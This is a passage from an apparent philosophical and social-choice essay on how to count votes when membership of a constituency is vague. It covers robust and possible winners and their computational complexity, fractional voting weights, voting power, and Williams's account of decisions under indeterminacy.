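The test for two options needs a small change to cover such cases. Option x robustly beats y exactly when its lead among the clear members exceeds the largest net gain y can make from any admissible set of borderline members. In the example with ten borderline members, B's largest net gain is five without the constraint and zero with it, so A, which leads by four among the clear members, robustly beats B only with the constraint.

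### Possible and necessary winners

Computer scientists studying a closely related problem call an option a necessary winner if it wins in every possible scenario and a possible winner if it wins in at least one. If the scenarios are sharpenings, a necessary winner is a robust winner. According to *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2014), Konczak and Lang introduced the problems of finding possible and necessary winners in 2005, for elections in which voters give only partial rankings. Researchers have since studied other sources of uncertainty. *Necessary President in Elections with Parties* (2026), for example, considers candidates who would win whichever nominees the other parties choose.

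Uncertainty about who will vote is the closest match to borderline membership. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (Wojtas, Magiera and colleagues, 2018) models elections in which some people will certainly vote and others are undecided about voting, but everyone's preferences are known. The certain voters correspond to clear members and the undecided ones to borderline members. *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2021) gives each voter a separate probability of voting.

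Uncertainty about who will vote is ordinary uncertainty, because each person will either turn up or stay at home. But as long as each uncertain voter's probability of voting is above 0 and below 1, an option has some chance of winning exactly when it would win with some subset of those voters taking part, whatever the exact probabilities are. The same test therefore applies to borderline members, even if it makes no sense to assign a probability to their membership.

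Trying every subset soon becomes impractical. Ten borderline members have 1,024 subsets, but 100 have more than a million trillion trillion. A method counts as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For NP-complete problems, nobody knows a fast method that always works, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The table shows the results when any subset may enter. Each voter gives a point to every option except their last choice under veto voting, and to each of their top k options under k-approval.

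| Rule | Does the option win under some sharpening? | Does it win under every sharpening? |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality and veto | Fast | Fast |
| k-approval | Fast | Fast |
| Borda count | NP-complete | Fast |
| Electing the Condorcet winner | NP-complete | Fast |
| Maximin | NP-complete | Hard if only a limited number may enter |

Imber and Kimelfeld found a simple way to identify possible winners under k-approval. To test whether x can win, they admit exactly those borderline members who would give x a point. Adding one of these members raises x's score by one and no other option's score by more than one. Leaving out the other borderline members doesn't change x's score and can't raise a rival's. So if x wins under any sharpening, it wins under this one.

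Testing for a necessary winner is often easy because the rivals can be checked one at a time. An option is not a necessary winner if at least one rival can overtake it under at least one sharpening. Under the Borda count, the worst sharpening for the option against a rival admits every borderline member who ranks that rival higher. In the instant-runoff example, B had 132 Borda points among the clear members and C had 112. Each borderline member who ranked the options C>A>B would give C two points and B none. B would still lead with nine such members, but ten would produce a tie.

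Testing for a possible winner is harder, because the option must beat every rival under a single sharpening. Suppose three clear members rank the options A>B>C, B>C>A and C>B>A, so A loses to both B and C by two to one. Some borderline members rank the options C>A>B, and counting one of them helps A against B but hurts it equally against C. The others rank them B>A>C, and counting one of them does the reverse. A can beat B under one sharpening and C under another, but never both under the same one. With many options, such trade-offs make the problem NP-complete. Imber and Kimelfeld prove this by translating a known hard puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to choose from a list of three-member sets so that the chosen sets cover every item exactly once.

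These difficulties arise only when there are many options. Three options can be ranked in only six ways, and the result depends only on how many borderline members enter with each ranking. For 100 borderline members, there are at most about 30 million combinations, which a computer can check. Wojtas and colleagues also report fast methods for plurality, k-approval and all Condorcet rules when everyone's preferences fit on a single line, but the preferences of borderline members may not fit.

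The difficulty of finding winners can depend on whether the doubt is about rankings or about who votes. According to Xia and Conitzer, finding possible winners under k-approval is NP-complete when rankings are incomplete, but it is fast when the doubt is about who votes. Under maximin, necessary winners are easy to find when rankings are incomplete but hard to find when the doubt is about who votes. So a method designed for vague preferences may not suit vague membership.

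Penumbral constraints can make the calculations harder. Bulteau, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections*, study campaigns in which recruiting one voter brings in a bundle of others, such as friends or relatives. This resembles the constraint "if this being is in, that one is too". Under plurality, deciding whether a campaign can make its candidate win is easy without bundles but NP-hard with bundles of only three voters. *On the Computational Complexity of Variants of Combinatorial Voter Control in Elections* (2017) extends this work to campaigns that try to stop a candidate from winning.

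In both studies the campaign can recruit only a limited number of people, a limit that organisers drawing the boundary of a constituency don't face. If all their constraints have the form "if this being is in, that one is too", the organisers can still test quickly whether a plurality winner is robust. For each rival, they can use standard methods for network problems to find the admissible set of borderline members that helps it most.

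### Silence in close votes

The supervaluationist approach gives no winner in many close votes, where borderline members matter most. A large borderline population can prevent a robust result even when the clear members agree. Suppose all 100 clear members prefer A and 100 borderline members prefer B. Admitting all the borderline members produces a tie, so A doesn't robustly win. B doesn't either, because A wins by 100 to 0 if the borderline members are left out. If fish and insects are borderline members of a constituency of all beings with preferences, borderline members will vastly outnumber human beings.

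A supervaluationist can reply that the method is right not to name a winner when equally admissible sharpenings give different ones, because choosing between them would favour one sharpening without justification. This is a good defence of the approach as an account of what the facts settle, but it gives organisers no guidance when they have to choose anyway.

The test is also stricter than necessary if it lets any subset of the borderline members enter. Suppose the clear members prefer A by 60 to 40, and 50 borderline members prefer A by 30 to 20. Admitting only the 20 who prefer B produces a tie at 60 votes each. But if all 50 have the same relevant capacities, no reasonable criterion of membership could separate them, so the organisers must admit all of them or none. A then wins by either 90 to 60 or 60 to 40.

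### Which sharpenings are admissible

Much therefore depends on which sharpenings count as admissible. Varzi considers this question notoriously difficult, both in practice and in principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some sharpenings would contain long runs of random verdicts that no rule could summarise, and that people could not realistically adopt them. For example, an electoral official could hardly use a sharpening that admitted every third octopus. This is a reason to require sharpenings to follow a criterion that can be stated. But people can still disagree about which criteria are reasonable, and anyone who knows how the borderline members would vote can argue for the criteria that suit their side.

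Adding a sharpening to the list can remove a robust result but never create one. Since a constraint shortens the list, organisers who are unsure about one should start without it. If A wins with every subset, they don't need to settle whether the more capable must be included first. If A wins only with the constraint, as in the 52 to 48 example, that result is only as secure as the claim that membership depends on capability.

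Organisers could also relax the requirement that a result hold under every sharpening. *Voting and vagueness* (Chase 2015) uses voting to explain vagueness, the reverse of the approach taken here. On this account, speakers of a language in effect vote for the sharpenings they find acceptable, and a statement is true if it is true under enough of those sharpenings, with context determining how many are enough. This threshold is rather like a voting rule applied to the sharpenings. Supervaluationists require a statement to be true under all of them, while subvaluationists require only one.

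If the sharpenings are like voters, they can produce the same paradoxes. Suppose three sharpenings lead to the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, and a comparison counts as true if it holds on at least two of them. Then it is true that A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A. Requiring a comparison to hold on all three avoids this cycle but leaves every pair unranked. Chase's proposal also depends on who belongs to the community of speakers. A toddler learning to talk may be a borderline case of a speaker, so the proposal still faces the original problem of who votes.

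### When admissibility is itself vague

Even if everyone agrees on the criterion, there may be no exact list of borderline members, because "borderline" is itself vague. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Some consider it an illusion, partly because ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Fine sees no natural point for the levels of vagueness to stop, although he thinks our intuitions run out after the second or third.

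Higher-order vagueness can make it indeterminate whether a result is robust. Suppose the clear members prefer A by 55 to 45 and nine borderline members prefer B. A's win is robust, because A still wins by 55 to 54 if all nine count. Now add two more beings who prefer B, each neither clearly borderline nor clearly an outsider. If both are borderline, B wins by 56 to 55 on the sharpening that counts everyone. Because it is indeterminate whether they are borderline, it is also indeterminate whether A determinately wins.

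Fine describes a cautious policy of treating anything that "smacks of being a borderline case" as a clear borderline case. Under this policy, A's victory in the example would no longer be robust, but the remaining robust results would be safer.

A robust result also has a measurable margin. If the clear members prefer A by 60 to 40 and ten borderline members prefer B, A wins by at least 60 to 50. A would still win with nine more borderline opponents, so the organisers don't need an exact list if they are confident that they have missed no more than nine doubtful cases. Doubts about clear members matter only if those members prefer A. Reclassifying one of them as borderline reduces the margin by one, because some sharpening would leave that member out. Reclassifying a clear member who prefers B changes nothing, since the worst sharpening for A would include that member anyway. In the 55 to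 45 vote, one more doubtful being who preferred B could produce a tie.

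## Fractional votes for borderline members

When 52 clear members prefer A, 48 prefer B, and ten borderline members all prefer B, no result is robust. The organisers could instead give each borderline member a fractional vote, with a weight w between 0 and 1. A then has 52 votes and B has 48 + 10w, so A wins if w is below 0.4, B wins if it is above 0.4, and they tie if it is exactly 0.4.

The organisers need a reason for choosing one weight over another. Three quite different reasons could lead them to 0.4:

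- Degree of membership: each of the ten is a member to degree 0.4, as degree theories of vagueness allow.
- Size of stake: the decision matters 0.4 times as much to each of the ten as to a typical clear member.
- Probability of membership: there is a fact about whether each of the ten belongs, and on the evidence the chance that it does is 40%.

These numbers depend on different things. Better evidence should move a probability towards 0 or 1, but a being that is a member to degree 0.4 stays at 0.4 even if we know everything about it. A being's stake varies between decisions. A patient near brain death may be a borderline member with a very large stake in whether treatment continues, while a healthy adult is a clear member who may have almost no stake in a bus route.

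Probabilities and degrees of truth also combine differently. If each of the ten belongs with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the probability that all ten belong is 0.4 to the tenth power, or about one in 10,000. But if each belongs to degree 0.4, "all ten belong" is also true to degree 0.4 by degree theorists' usual rule for "and".

Degree theory doesn't imply that a member to degree 0.4 should get 0.4 of a vote. Suppose every member has one full vote. A then wins if at least seven of the ten are non-members, and B wins if at least five are members. Each being is a non-member to degree 0.6, so by the usual rules for "and" and "or", "A wins" is true to degree 0.6 and "B wins" to degree 0.4. Adding up fractional votes gives a tie instead. A degree theorist needs a further moral premise to justify the fractions, namely that a being's voting weight should equal its degree of membership.

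### Weighted counts and lotteries

The organisers could give each borderline member a 40% chance of a full vote instead of counting 0.4 of each borderline ballot. López-Guerra (2021) discusses a precedent, the enfranchisement lottery, in which only a random sample of citizens votes in any given election. Here, all the clear members would vote, and the draw would apply only to the ten borderline members.

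On average, B gains four votes from the ten under either method, but the results differ. The table also shows what happens if a single draw admits either all ten or none.

| Weight or chance | Weighted count | Separate draw for each being | One draw for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | A wins by 52 to 51 | A 65%, B 15%, tie 20% | A 70%, B 30% |
| 0.4 | Tie at 52 | A 38%, B 37%, tie 25% | A 60%, B 40% |
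| 0.5 | B wins by 53 to 52 | A 17%, B 62%, tie 21% | A 50%, B 50% |

The same percentages apply without a lottery if membership is a fact that the organisers don't know. Each percentage is then the chance that an option would win among the true members. Separate draws represent separate uncertainties about each being, while a single draw represents uncertainty about one question that settles all ten cases, such as whether animals with a certain kind of brain are conscious.

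This difference does not affect a weighted count, which compares the average number of members who would get what they want. At a weight of 0.4, that number is 52 for either option, however the ten cases are linked. With a single draw, A wins more often, but by four votes to B's six, so the two balance out (0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6). Weighting by probability therefore suits organisers who want to satisfy as many members as possible on average. Organisers who want the option most likely to be the rightful winner also need to know how the cases are linked. Both aims assume that there is a fact about who belongs.

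A small change in weight can matter a lot. At a weight of 0.39, A wins the weighted count 52 to 51.9, so the ten ballots don't affect who wins. If each ballot instead has a separate 39% chance of being counted, B still wins 34% of the time.

With three options, a fractional vote can even elect an option that loses wherever the line is drawn. In the earlier instant-runoff vote, 40 clear members ranked the options C>B>A, 32 ranked them B>C>A and 28 ranked them A>B>C. Suppose there are also 50 borderline members who rank them A>B>C, and that either all 50 belong or none do. If none do, B wins. If all do, A wins with 78 of 150 first choices. But if each of the 50 gets a weight of 0.4, they add 20 votes to A's 28, B drops out with 32, and C, the last choice of all 50, beats A by 72 to 48.

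Scoring rules are safer in that an option that wins both with all the borderline members and with none of them also wins when they all have the same fractional weight. This is because the option's lead over each rival changes at a constant rate as that weight rises.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

The most developed case for unequal votes comes from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that power in any decision should be proportional to each person's stake in it. They measure stakes by how the options affect a person's interests, not by how strongly the person feels. Equal votes are then a special case for decisions in which stakes are roughly equal, as they think is true of most general elections. They also point out that every election already weights people unequally, giving members a weight of one and outsiders zero.

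They give three arguments for the principle. Equal respect supports equal power only when stakes are similar, because otherwise people with a lot to lose have to submit to people who are barely affected. Autonomy favours proportionality, since people have more control over their own lives if they have more power over the decisions that affect them most. The third argument is a theorem showing that suitably weighted majorities always choose the socially best option.

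An example shows how the theorem works. Three people would have the following levels of welfare under three options.

| Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cho | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 7 | 10 |

With equal votes, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The cycle disappears if each person's vote in each comparison is weighted by the difference between the two options for that person. Between A and B, Ana's vote counts for 8, Cho's for 5 and Ben's for 2, so A wins by 13 to 2. A also beats C by 10 to 2, and C beats B by 6 to 3. Each lead equals the difference between the two options' totals. This always happens, because the winning side's weights are what its members gain and the losing side's weights are what its members lose, so an option wins exactly when the gains are greater than the losses.

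Brighouse and Fleurbaey state the theorem more generally. They transform each person's welfare with a function f that can give priority to people who are badly off. A person's weight in the choice between x and y is |f(welfare under x) − f(welfare under y)|. If f is the square root, someone whose welfare would rise from 1 to 4 has the same weight as someone whose welfare would rise from 81 to 100. The theorem assumes that everyone votes according to their own interests.

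Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a stake measures how much a decision matters to someone, without showing which option that person prefers. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who could measure stakes this precisely would already know the best option and wouldn't need a vote. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) give an example in which organisers might know roughly how much residents have at stake before knowing how those residents will vote. A city considers allowing taller buildings. The 10% of residents who might lose their homes would each gain 100 if the proposal passed, and the 90% who own homes would each gain 1 if it failed. With equal votes the proposal fails, although passing it would produce more than ten times as much welfare.

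Flanigan and colleagues also prove a guarantee for ranked ballots. Without information about stakes, no deterministic voting rule can put any limit on how much worse the winner is than the best option. If organisers weight each vote by the gap between that voter's best and worst outcomes and then use plurality, the winner among m options provides at least 1/m of the greatest possible welfare. No deterministic rule that weights votes by stakes can guarantee more.

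Angell and Huseby also want votes to be proportional to stakes, but their reason is autonomy. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal, but pass if each person has more than half the voting weight on the proposal that matters most to them.

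Angell and Huseby apply this criterion to each decision separately, whereas Goodin and Tanasoca propose giving everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object with the case of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and acquire the same interest in Australian border rules. France is more powerful than Sweden, so equalising Albert's and Brita's total power would mean giving Albert less say than Brita in Australia, although the rules affect them equally. A fixed total also does little to resolve the status of borderline members, because somebody would still have to decide whether an octopus gets a full share, part of one or nothing.

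Angell and Huseby also reject the priority that Brighouse and Fleurbaey give to the worst-off. They argue that disadvantaged voters may hold mistaken views about justice and use their extra weight to elect someone who makes them worse off. They add that people disagree about what justice requires, and that building one answer into the weights prevents them from deciding the matter together. The first objection has force because the theorem assumes that people vote in their own interests, and the second because somebody has to choose f before the vote.

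Angell and Huseby also raise a weaker objection. They think that under the priority rule, two equally well-off people would get equal weights even if a decision affected one of them greatly and the other barely. But in the theorem, weights depend on the difference a decision makes to each person, so the person it barely affects has a weight close to zero.

Giving each being a vote in proportion to its stake, and none if it has nothing at stake, avoids the question of who belongs when the being clearly has interests, as a foreign resident or an infant does. It does not work for an octopus if there is no fact about whether it has interests, because giving it even a small stake, such as 0.4, assumes that it has some. The organisers could multiply its stake by its degree of membership, so that a stake of 5 and a degree of 0.4 would give it two votes. This would be an ordinary calculation of expected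 value if the 0.4 were a probability, but since it is a degree, the calculation needs the same moral premise as before.

### When half a vote has no power

Even if the organisers agree that a being should have half as much say as a clear member, giving it half a vote may not achieve this. Suppose it votes on a proposal alongside three full voters. There are 3.5 votes in total, so a majority requires more than 1.75. Any two full voters have a majority on their own, while one full voter and the half vote together have only 1.5, so the half vote can never change the result.

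With a fourth full voter, a majority requires more than 2.25 votes, so the half vote decides the result whenever the full voters split two against two. This happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote. A full voter is also decisive in 6 of the 16 combinations of the other votes. In 3 of these, one other full voter and the half voter are in favour, and in the other 3, two other full voters are in favour and the half voter is against. The half vote therefore has as much power as a full one, as would a vote of 0.01.

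The same thing happens in larger groups. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, show that a lighter voter added to n equal voters has no power if n is odd and the same power as everyone else if n is even. A real example is the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, formed in 1958, which de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026), in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*, call a textbook design failure. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A resolution needed 12 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the others cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

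These calculations use the Banzhaf measure of power, which is the probability that a voter is decisive if all the others vote by tossing fair coins. In 1967, New York's highest court cited Banzhaf's work when it ruled that county representatives' power to affect the passage of laws, rather than their number of votes, should be roughly proportional to the population they represent.

In large electorates, power often follows weight. Lindner and Machover prove that under simple majority rule, the ratio between two voters' powers approaches the ratio between their weights as the electorate grows, provided the weights are whole numbers from a finite list and those that keep recurring have no common factor greater than 1. Votes of 0.4 and 1 are equivalent to votes of 2 and 5, so they meet these conditions if both kinds of voter keep joining, but not if there is only ever one borderline member.

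In a group with 100 clear members, ten borderline members are enough to bring power close to weight. If only one being with a weight of 0.4 votes alongside the clear members, it and each clear member are decisive about 8% of the time. With ten such beings, each is decisive about 3.1% of the time and each clear member about 7.9%, if making or breaking a tie counts as half. Each borderline member then has about 39% of a clear member's power.

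Supermajority rules cause a different problem. De Raaij and colleagues describe Ontario County in New York, where one of them had to find weights that would match each town's power to its population. For votes requiring a three-quarters majority, the town of Victor, with 14.1% of the population, got 26.5% of the weight, enough to veto any proposal, although its measured power closely matched its population. The method treated votes as coin tosses, which almost never produce a three-quarters majority, so it measured power from very rare cases. They suggest assuming instead that each voter says yes with a probability equal to the required majority, here 75%. They prove that, under mild conditions, this makes power proportional to weight in large electorates.

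Coin tosses are also a poor model of people who agree with each other. In the vote between A and B, the ten borderline members all prefer B, so at a weight of 0.4 each they act as a bloc of four votes. The plaintiffs in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1993), a federal case about weighted voting in New York, quoted the US Supreme Court's description of the Banzhaf method as "an unrealistic approach".

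Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that a voter's weight and power can differ. In their example, a person with one vote faces three people with two votes each and so never affects the result. They reply that their theorem requires weights, not power, to be proportional to stakes, and that power cannot be divided finely in a small group anyway. With two voters, either one has all the power or they share it equally.

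This is a good reply if the aim is to choose the best option. When three people each have twice as much at stake as a fourth, any two of the three outweigh the third and fourth combined, so the fourth person's preference should never change the result. The reply is less satisfactory if the vote is supposed to show respect, because a half vote that can never change the result gives a being no real influence.

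### Equality

Many people believe that everyone who votes should have an equal vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey partly agree, and reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. They think that a publicly acknowledged low moral status would seriously hurt people. They therefore favour treating everyone above a threshold of competence equally, and they accept age as a test for children because most children acquire competence at similar ages.

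This concern counts against weighting by degree of membership more than against weighting by stake. A 15-year-old with a small stake in pensions policy might have a large one in school reform, so her weight would vary by issue, like anyone else's. If she had 0.4 of a vote because she was only 0.4 of a member, she would have the lower status in every decision. The objection is much weaker for a fish, which can't feel the insult.

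Some supporters of fractional votes think such votes express equality, properly understood. A contribution to GLOBALCIT's *Let me vote in your country*, which proposes votes across national borders, combines fuzzy set theory with a proportional understanding of equality. However, the boundaries in that proposal are "differentiated but clearly specified". A law that gives neighbouring countries' citizens a stated share of representation creates exact categories, so it doesn't show what share a borderline member such as an octopus should have.

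Supervaluationists have a stronger objection, which is that a vote of 0.4 is wrong on every sharpening. If all members are entitled to one vote, a borderline member should have one vote on some sharpenings and none on the others. A defender of fractions could reply that they limit the error, since half a vote is wrong by at most half a vote, whereas a full vote or no vote might be wrong by a whole one. But even a small error in the count can change the winner.

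It also matters who casts the fractional vote. The US Constitution originally counted three fifths of the enslaved population when allocating seats in the House of Representatives. Enslaved people could not vote, so the fraction increased the power of the states that enslaved them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the votes of people who cannot represent themselves to whichever trustees are most likely to consider those people's interests. For the main political issues, they suggest dividing children's representation equally among all voters. But if the 100 clear members shared ten extra votes equally and voted as before, A would win by 57.2 to 52.8. The ten borderline members would affect the result only if voters cast the extra votes differently from their own.

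### The choice of scale

The old objection to exact degrees has practical consequences here, because a weight of 0.4 produces a tie and 0.41 makes B the winner. If the organisers can only rank beings from more to less clearly a member, they could just as well square all the degrees. Squaring would preserve the order, but it would turn 0.5 into 0.25 and change the result from a 53–52 win for B to a 52–50.5 win for A.

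Stakes are also hard to put on one scale. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which weights people's say by their stakes, acknowledges that money may fail to capture dignity, rights or irreversible harm, and that a subjective scale can be changed in ways that alter the ratios between people. Even when welfare is known exactly, a stake can be measured in several ways. Flanigan and colleagues ask whether someone who values three options at 1, 1 and 0 has more at stake than someone who values them at 1, 0 and 0. Their stakes are equal if measured by the gap between the best and worst options, but the first person's is twice as large if measured by the sum of the values.

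For this reason Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes separately for each pair of options. The first person has nothing at stake between the first two options, and the second person has nothing at stake between the last two. Their theorem therefore doesn't support a single fixed weight of 0.4 for all octopuses in all decisions.

*The Axiom of Consent* recommends testing whether a result stays the same on every plausible scale. When there are two options and all borderline members have the same weight, if A leads by L among the clear members and B leads by d among the borderline members, B wins when the weight exceeds L/d. In the vote with ten borderline members, this threshold is 4/10, so organisers who agree that the weight should be between 0.1 and 0.3 can declare A the winner without agreeing on an exact number.

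Rough estimates are often good enough. In the housing example, the 10% who might lose their homes win if each of their votes counts for more than nine homeowners' votes, so the estimate of 100 could be far too high without changing the result. Flanigan and colleagues prove that approximate information about stakes still limits how bad the winner can be, and that the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error. But their result assumes that stakes have true values to approximate, and a being's stakes have no true value if there is no fact about whether it has interests.

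### Many beings with small votes

Enough borderline members can outvote everyone else, however small the weight each one gets. Suppose all 1,000 people in a town want to dredge its harbour, and proxies vote against the plan on behalf of 200,000 fish, each with 0.01 of a vote. The fish win by 2,000 to 1,000. At a weight of 0.004 they would lose by 1,000 to 800, and at 0.006 they would win by 1,200 to 1,000. So the result can depend on whether a fish's degree of membership is 0.004 or 0.006, and nobody could defend a figure that precise.

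How worrying this is depends on the reason for the weight. If each fish has a hundredth as much at stake as each person, the fish together have twice as much at stake as the town. Anyone who thinks the option with the greatest total welfare should win has to accept that the fish should win, just as they accept that the residents who might lose their homes should defeat a larger number of homeowners.

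If 0.01 is a probability, it matters whether each fish's chance of being a member is independent of the others'. If it is, about 2,000 fish would almost certainly be members, and they would outvote the town. But whether fish are conscious is more plausibly a single question with the same answer for all of them. In that case, there is a 99% chance that no fish is a member and the true constituency unanimously favours dredging. The weighted count still favours the fish, because it gives each of the 200,000 fish 0.01 of a vote.

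The result is hardest to defend if 0.01 is a degree of membership. Adding up the degrees assumes that 200,000 beings, each barely a member, together matter as much as 2,000 clear members. The idea of a degree does not require this, since a hundred people who are each very slightly tall do not add up to one tall person.

One response is to give no vote to beings with very little at stake. In *Optimal enfranchisement*, Fleurbaey and Lojkine (2025) study decisions that affect some people more than others. If opinions follow the same pattern whichever people hold them, they find it best to restrict the vote to those with the highest stakes, and to restrict it further when stakes are more concentrated. A wider vote has an advantage if everyone independently favours "yes" with the same probability and that probability isn't one half, because more voters then make the right decision more likely.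 These results support excluding the fish from a decision that barely affects them, but not from one such as draining the harbour, which might kill them.

The organisers could also cap the total weight of the borderline members. With a cap of 100 votes, the fish in the example would have 0.0005 of a vote each and would win only when the people's lead was below 100. The cap would prevent the fish from overruling a united town and limit what anyone could gain by creating more borderline members. But if the number of fish doubled naturally, each fish's vote would be worth half as much, even though each fish would have no less at stake.

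## How to act when the result is indeterminate

In the vote with ten borderline members, neither A nor B wins robustly, and organisers who can't justify a particular fractional weight still have to declare a winner. Philosophers have studied a similar problem for one person acting alone. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, Williams (2014) asks what someone should do when the right choice depends on a question that no fact settles.

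### Alpha's investment

Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, which Williams borrows from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. A person named Omega will come out, and it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about what happens to himself. A broker offers him an investment in which he gives up $100 now and Omega receives thousands. If he refuses, he will spend the $100 on a party before he goes in.

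Williams gives Alpha's life up to that point a value of −100, and adds 100 for the extra years if he survives, 100 for the riches and 10 for the party.

| Alpha's choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, he could compare the average value of each option. Investing would average 0 and rejecting −40, so he should invest. But Alpha already knows every fact about the Cabinet, and those facts don't determine which column applies to him.

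Williams imagines making the offer to many duplicates of Alpha, with prizes of different sizes. They could respond in four ways. They might always accept, always reject, or accept whenever the prize is above some threshold. Or they might be inconstant, so that some accept and others reject the same offer.

The following table extends Williams's case to constituencies, which he does not discuss. It matches each pattern with a way of handling the ten borderline members.

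| Alpha's pattern | Counterpart for borderline members | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | Always include them | B wins by 58 to 52 |
| Always reject | Always exclude them | A wins by 52 to 48 |
| Accept above a threshold | Weigh their votes | B wins if each vote has a weight above 0.4 |
| Inconstant | Pick a sharpening arbitrarily and stay bound by it | Depends on the sharpening |

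### The argument against always excluding

Williams argues that always rejecting treats an indeterminate case as a determinate one:

1. Alpha's self-interested choices should take account of Omega's welfare if and only if Omega is Alpha.
2. Someone who always rejects never takes account of Omega's welfare.
3. If always rejecting is right, it follows that Omega is not Alpha.
4. But it is indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha, so always rejecting cannot be determinately right.

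A parallel argument counts against always accepting, because it would follow that Omega is Alpha. Both arguments depend on the first premise, which assumes that identity is what matters in survival. Derek Parfit denied this assumption.

The counterpart of that premise is that an aggregation rule should count a being's preferences if and only if the being is a member. This is plausible for a welfare sum, which is meant to add up the welfare of the members and nobody else. It is less plausible for ballots. A country may deny the vote to a mature 16-year-old because testing everyone's maturity would be expensive and open to abuse, without implying that she lacks anything a voter needs.

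Even for a welfare sum, the argument only rules out one justification for excluding borderline members, and doesn't show that organisers must include any of them. Suppose some organisers arbitrarily pick a sharpening that happens to exclude all ten borderline members. If they stay bound by it, they will behave exactly like organisers who always exclude borderline members. The only difference is that they could have picked another sharpening, and don't claim that the facts required this one.

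Sometimes, though, excluding everyone whose status is indeterminate is wrong on every sharpening. In the earlier example of a party branch that split into two committees, on every sharpening exactly one committee is the original branch. Barring both would deprive a member of its vote, and admitting both would give a vote to an outsider. If the party wants a constituency that matches some sharpening, it has to pick one committee.

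Williams rejects thresholds for a different reason. He thinks they make sense only if indeterminacy is a kind of ignorance or truth comes in degrees, so people who reject both theories are left with inconstancy. This argument won't persuade an epistemicist or a degree theorist. Williams offers it as a reason to explore inconstant choice, and he spends most of the paper asking what would make such a choice rational.

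### Picking a sharpening and staying bound by it

Williams starts with a rule called Caprice, which permits an act if and only if it is best on at least one sharpening. Alpha may therefore either invest or reject. But Caprice would also permit Alpha to favour the same sharpening every time, so Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which Alpha should choose at random, with each act's probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

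In the vote between A and B, the probability of choosing B under Randomize depends on which sharpenings are allowed. If the ten borderline members must enter in a fixed order, B wins on six of the 11 sharpenings, so the organisers should choose B with a probability of about 55%. If any subset may enter, the probability rises to 62%. If all ten must enter together or not at all, it falls to 50%. Williams allows a theory to give some sharpenings more weight than others, but the organisers would then need a reason for those weights.

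Both rules have problems when one choice follows another. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers to return half the money, enough for a mediocre party, on the condition that Omega gets nothing.

| Alpha's course of action | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Reject at the start | +10 | −90 |
| Invest, then refuse the buyback | +100 | −100 |
| Invest, then accept the buyback | +5 | −95 |

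Investing is best on one sharpening, and accepting the buyback is best on the other. But doing both leaves a person worse off on either sharpening than rejecting the first offer would. If Alpha chose at random each time, with even and independent chances, he would do both a quarter of the time.

Williams proposes that Alpha keep a record of which sharpenings remain. Whenever Alpha acts, he rules out every sharpening on which the act was not best, and his later acts must be best on one that remains. By investing, he rules out the sharpening on which he is not Omega, so he must refuse the buyback.

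A public body can make the same mistake. Suppose a council treats fish as members and builds a fish pass, which lowers the townspeople's welfare by 10 units and would raise the fish's by 30. Before any fish has used it, a builder offers to buy the site for a sum that would raise the townspeople's welfare by 5. The council then decides to exclude fish and accepts the offer. The townspeople have lost 5 units overall and the fish have gained nothing, so never building the pass would have been better on either sharpening.

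Williams's record of live sharpenings also makes early decisions work like precedents. He illustrates this with 99 colour patches between red and orange, which give 100 places to draw the line. Someone asked about each patch in turn will almost certainly call the first one red. If she calls the first 90 red, she has a 90% chance of calling the next one red too, although it is distinctly orange. Similarly, if officials use Randomize on the ten borderline members in their fixed order, the fifth starts with a six in 11 chance of admission, which rises to six in seven once the officials have admitted the first four.

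### Elga's objection and mind-making

Adam Elga found a problem with this approach. Suppose Alpha can take a payment worth 1 to put off his decision for five minutes. Delaying seems obviously right, since it leaves him better off by 1 whatever he eventually chooses. But Alpha knows that he will choose between investing and rejecting at random, with even chances. If he is Omega, delaying is worth the average of 100 and 10, plus 1, which is 56, less than the 100 he would get by investing now. If he is not Omega, delaying is worth −94, less than the −90 he would get by rejecting now. Neither sharpening recommends delay, so Caprice and Randomize forbid it.

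Williams agrees that Alpha should delay, and considers several ways to reach that conclusion within his theory. Alpha could choose between whole plans, such as "delay, then invest", which is worth 101 if he is Omega. But real people can't plan for every contingency, so Williams suggests that each sharpening has a recommended complete plan, and that people need only avoid steps that no live plan includes. Every plan includes the delay, so Alpha may delay. The drawback is that his choice no longer follows in the usual way from what he currently believes and wants.

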